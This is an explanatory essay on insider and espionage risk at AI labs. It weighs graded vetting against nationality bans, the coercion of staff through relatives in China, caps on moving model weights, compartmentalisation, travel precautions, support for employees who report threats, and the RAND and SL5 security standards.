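Just Security proposes three levels of vetting within such a plan. For most staff, the lab would check only their legal status and whether they appear on government lists, such as sanctions lists. The lab would also review the foreign contacts of employees who query unreleased models or test models for knowledge of weapons or hacking. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuous checks, modelled on the SEAD-4 guidelines for security clearances.

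The US government also grades its own posts. RAND, an American research organisation, explains that a "public trust" post involves no classified information, but the agency must still judge whether a candidate is suitable. Posts with access to classified information require a security clearance.

The table applies the proposal to three invented employees.

| | Chinese national on a product team | Chinese national with weight access | US citizen with debts and weight access |
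|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Designs a chatbot's payment pages | Runs large training jobs | Runs large training jobs |
| Vetting | Legal status and lists | Questionnaire, interviews, continuous checks | The same |
| Likely concern | None | Parents and a flat in Nanjing | $150,000 in gambling debts |
| Possible safeguards | None beyond the usual | Travel plan, a named person to call about threats | Repayment plan, regular financial checks |
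| Under a ban on Chinese nationals | Loses the job | Loses the job | Keeps access, with no questions about debt |

The product designer gains most from graded vetting, because under a ban she would lose a job that gives her access to nothing a foreign state would want. The man who runs training jobs would face intrusive questions, and if he is on a work visa, the lab might also need an export licence for him. His American colleague would answer the same questions. The colleague's debts are the more familiar danger, because in the published record many more thieves acted for money than under threat.

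However, the man from Nanjing can't remove the risk that comes from having parents in China, as his colleague can by paying off his debts. The SEAD-4 guidelines partly allow for this. Officials can discount debts if the person is making a good-faith effort to repay them, and relatives abroad if the person has deep and long-standing ties to the United States. A lab that accepted a repayment plan but treated parents in China as a permanent bar would be reimposing most of the nationality rule through its questionnaire.

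Nobody has published a test of whether vetting like this prevents coercion, and the evidence on vetting in general is discouraging. Many of the American spies in Katherine Herbig's research held security clearances. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reported in November 2026 that security specialists were recommending lie-detector tests for AI staff and checks on their social lives and finances. US law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found in 2003 that such tests were too inaccurate for screening employees. In its hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. The engineer would pass even a perfect lie-detector test taken before her father's call, because she would be answering honestly.

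### Foreign ties as a test

To review foreign contacts, a lab could borrow the "substantive contacts" test from the US arms-export rules. The test covers regular travel to a prohibited country such as China, business ties to it, keeping a home there, drawing a salary from it, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. The rules presume that an employee with substantive contacts might divert the technology, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

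Read literally, the test comes close to selecting by nationality. The engineer talks to her parents, who are Chinese nationals, so she has substantive contacts, and so does almost every other Chinese citizen at her lab. If a review flagged 95 of a lab's 100 Chinese nationals, managers would learn little more than they could from a list of passports.

The lab could ask more narrowly whether officials have ever contacted the employee or a relative about the employee's work, whether a Chinese public body pays the employee, and whether the employee has guarantors in China for a scholarship. Those questions might flag 15 people instead of 95, but they would miss the engineer until the officers visited her parents. Leverage through relatives is common among Chinese nationals, so asking about it would flag most of them.

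The contacts test still differs from a passport rule in some cases. It would flag an American with a business partner in Shenzhen and clear a Chinese citizen whose whole family had moved to Vancouver. What the lab does with the answer matters more. If an engineer reports having parents in China and the lab responds with a conversation about travel and a telephone number to call, the engineer loses little by answering truthfully. If the lab responds by removing the engineer from the project, the review works as a ban, and staff will learn to say less about their families.

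### Limits on what one person can take

Shops with time-lock safes often put up a notice that staff cannot open them, because a robber gains nothing by threatening a cashier who cannot comply. A lab can protect its employees in the same way if the people making threats know what employees cannot do.

Such limits are easiest to apply to model weights. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for defending labs against the most capable states, weights would stay on isolated machines called weight enclaves, and a physical cap would limit how much data could leave them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the cap is 5 gigabytes a day, someone who used the entire allowance would need more than a year to copy them:

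2,000 ÷ 5 = 400 days

Labs can also require several people to approve any movement of weights, so that coercing one of them is not enough.

The same cap would do almost nothing to protect text. Linwei Ding took about 2,400 pages of trade secrets from Google. At 3 kilobytes a page, they would amount to about 7 megabytes as plain text, which someone could send out under the cap in about two minutes. The cap also wouldn't stop an engineer from explaining a training method aloud.

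*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how labs could protect this kind of knowledge and lists 44 ways an adversary could acquire it. The experts consulted for the report rated human spying and weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of adversary, from amateurs to leading states. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that fewer people know a whole method.

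Suppose 300 people at a lab know its complete training recipe, and 60 of them have close relatives in China. If the lab divided the recipe so that only 15 people knew all of it, and it chose them without regard to nationality, about three would have such relatives:

60 ÷ 300 × 15 = 3

State security could still threaten the others, but it would have to piece the method together from several people, any of whom might go to the FBI. The lab would have reduced the exposure by 95 per cent without removing anyone for holding a Chinese passport.

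The drawback is that researchers learn less from one another. Someone who doesn't know why another team dropped an idea may spend a month trying it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the tension between security and productivity to be sharper for know-how than for model weights, because know-how spreads through ordinary conversation.

Some labs already restrict where their staff can go. OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to Constantin. Neither company has published evidence that these barriers have stopped a leak.

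In August 2025 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC said its monitoring had detected unauthorised activity that might have leaked trade secrets. Prosecutors charged three former employees over the copying of files on TSMC's most advanced chips. One of them had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. The case shows that monitoring can catch employees who take files, although TSMC found the activity only after it had happened. Google's monitoring missed Ding for more than a year because he pasted text into notes. Both cases involved willing thieves who left digital traces, so they give little reason to expect monitoring to detect a coerced engineer who passes on secrets in conversation.

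### Trips home

Before the engineer flies to Hangzhou for New Year, her lab could suspend her access to its systems and lend her a phone and laptop with no company files. Officers who searched the devices would find no company files, and she could not log in even if they ordered her to. When she returned, the security team would wipe the devices and ask whether anyone had shown an interest in her work.

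These precautions would burden the lab very little, and it could apply them to every employee with the same access who visits a country where officials can search devices. A rule that applied only to Chinese staff would not cover an American colleague who goes to a conference in Shanghai. Suspending remote log-ins might also have exposed Ding, who worked from China while an intern swiped Ding's badge in California.

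Clean devices do not protect what she remembers. The lab could prohibit the trip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions for researchers among the measures for the two highest levels of protection. But stopping her from seeing a sick parent would impose a hardship much like the one state security might threaten. She might resign, or go without telling anyone. A better rule would let her travel after a private briefing, with an agreed time to check in and the number of a lawyer to call if officials stopped her from leaving.

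Most of the travel advice labs have given concerns seduction and flattery, so it would not help an employee whose home state is putting pressure on their family. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had warned staff that year about risks such as strangers at industry events and drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies had discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, which would be profiling by sex and marital status instead of nationality.

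### Reporting a threat

The engineer will report the visit only if she expects to be better off for doing so. A lab could promise in advance that she would not lose her job or pay for reporting, that only a few named people would know, and that any loss of access would be temporary and have a set review date. It probably could not promise to leave her access unchanged, because officers might already be telling her what to collect.

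A coerced employee would need her own lawyer, because the lab's lawyers represent the lab and may have to put its interests before hers. The lab could pay for an independent one. American law also gives her some protection if she goes to the FBI. The Economic Espionage Act, as amended in 2016, lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. She could explain which secrets her home state's officers wanted without facing a trade-secret claim from her employer.

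How much the lab could help her family depends on the threat. If officers threatened her father's pension, probably worth a few hundred dollars a month, the lab could easily afford to replace it. It could also pay for immigration lawyers and flights if her parents wanted to leave and China let them go. It could do much less if officers threatened to detain her father. Publicizing the payments might encourage officers to switch to threats that money can't offset, so the lab should tell staff that help exists but keep the details private.

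Labs have published little about helping a threatened employee. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. These measures protect the company, but they would not give a threatened employee a reason to come forward.

Some evidence suggests that people report approaches from strangers. IANS describes a Google AI engineer whom a woman approached at a gym in New York in 2026. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He told Google's security team and then heard that she was most likely a spy. However, he lost nothing by reporting her, and she had no hold over his family.

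American defence contractors cleared for classified work must by law report suspicious contacts. In the 2025 financial year, they and cleared universities sent the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency more than 22,000 reports, down from about 32,000, according to IANS. The agency identified roughly 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to obtain sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700. If each attempt came from a single report, about one report in eight led the agency to an attempt, compared with one in twelve before.

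These figures show that an industry can make reporting routine, but not how many approaches went unreported or how many reports involved threats to relatives. Cleared staff are normally American citizens, so fewer of them have parents within the foreign state's reach. No published study compares companies that offer threatened employees legal and family support with companies that do not.

### California's background-report law

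Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group blames a California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, for hindering counterintelligence checks. The law applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. It requires disclosure and the candidate's written permission. The candidate can also tick a box to receive a copy of the report, which the employer must generally send within three business days of getting it. A candidate can sue over a breach for actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater.

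Lyons objects to giving candidates that copy. If a candidate were working for a foreign intelligence service, the copy would reveal what the investigators had found and perhaps how. An honest investigator might therefore leave the most useful material out of the report.

The complaint is strongest for checks on new candidates. The law lifts these duties when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so a lab investigating missing files need not warn the suspect. But that exception would not clearly cover the engineer, who might be a target but whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

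The law also restricts labs less when they make their own inquiries about candidates. An employer that does so must generally give the candidate copies of any public records it collects, such as court judgments, but it need not share its own analysis. A lab could buy a factual report, let the candidate correct it, and have its own staff judge the risk.

The right to a copy matters especially to Chinese applicants, because many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. Márquez reports in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* that some companies use data from the intelligence firm Strider about foreign attempts to recruit scientists. If a candidate's name comes up, the company can look into that person's family and finances. But the name might belong to another scientist, and even a correct match may only mean that somebody tried to recruit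 the candidate, who could have refused. A candidate who never sees the report cannot correct a mistaken match or explain what happened.

### Whom the labs are hiring

According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chip designer Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm said there were too few experienced people to meet the demand.

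Job advertisements have changed too. In early 2024 OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, Huxiu reported. By November 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance to piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews. Anthropic advertised for someone to track state-backed hacking groups, and its internal-risk staff conduct sensitive interviews.

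Experienced investigators should be better at distinguishing a coerced employee from a willing thief, but a security clearance normally requires American citizenship, and many of the investigators labs recruit come from the intelligence services or the FBI. A Chinese researcher who followed the case of Anming Hu, whom FBI agents pressed to spy on China and then investigated for nearly two years, may not want to confide in a former agent. A lab could let employees report to someone outside the investigations team, such as an independent lawyer, who would explain their options before any investigator learned who they were.

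Executives need the same scrutiny because they have some of the widest access. Jensen Huang, an American citizen, lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He told congressional leaders he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets leaked. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen by the time security staff raise concerns. According to Huxiu, corporate security teams usually lack the power to overrule executives.

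### What security policies and standards ask

Anthropic's published safety policy explicitly excluded the engineer's situation from one of its main security standards. In the May 2025 version, the standard for its most capable models at the time did not require protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom the policy defined as people with lasting access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Critics objected that this definition might cover hundreds of people, including some at outside cloud companies.

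Google DeepMind took a different approach in its 2025 safety framework and tied its security recommendations to RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Each level is based on the adversary a lab needs to stop. The third covers criminal gangs and insider threats, and the fourth and fifth cover increasingly determined operations by capable states. An employee who steals for herself belongs at the third level. The engineer has the same access, but the people directing her could also use a state's hackers, so a lab would need the fourth or fifth level to protect itself.

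Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a similar scale for training methods and other know-how. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, a lab would formally classify its information and run an insider-threat programme. They think leading developers could start on this immediately. The fourth and fifth add isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Labs might need government help to reach these levels.

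The SL5 standard, named after RAND's fifth security level, goes into more detail about staff. It comes from a task force that draws on a network of experts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. According to the standard's *Security Architecture Overview*, labs would sort people into five tiers by their access to the most sensitive models and critical infrastructure. For the two highest tiers, labs would interview the employee and their referees. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they would work in pairs. Some restrictions would continue after they left the job.

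Labs would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, according to the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, and sooner if monitoring raised a concern. If a threat began at a random point between checks, the average wait until the next one would be half the interval:

18 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and 13 ÷ 2 = 6.5 months

Shortening the interval therefore saves about two and a half months, which helps little if officers need only one conversation. Working in pairs would do more to stop a coerced employee from copying weights, but it wouldn't stop her from describing a training method at her parents' home.

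The task force says labs could vet the highest tiers by relying on government investigators under a formal partnership or by running a private version of the clearance system. It considers the partnership stronger but says it may require new legal authority. In *Open Questions*, the task force says it is unsure whether private vetting can be sufficient. That doubt seems justified, because even if a lab interviews the engineer's former colleagues in California, it has no safe way to find out who has been visiting her parents.

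In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level of RAND's scale for the security of model weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact level. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 had already described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no leading developer was secure against them.

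The assessments concerned weights, so a lab that reached a higher level could still lose its training methods through a coerced employee. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said that the two companies would have to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access to improve their security (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Restricting access would help against coercion as well as hacking, but it could slow the development of new models. If only one lab accepted the delay, it might fall behind its competitors. This supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that laws or regulations should require labs to do more.
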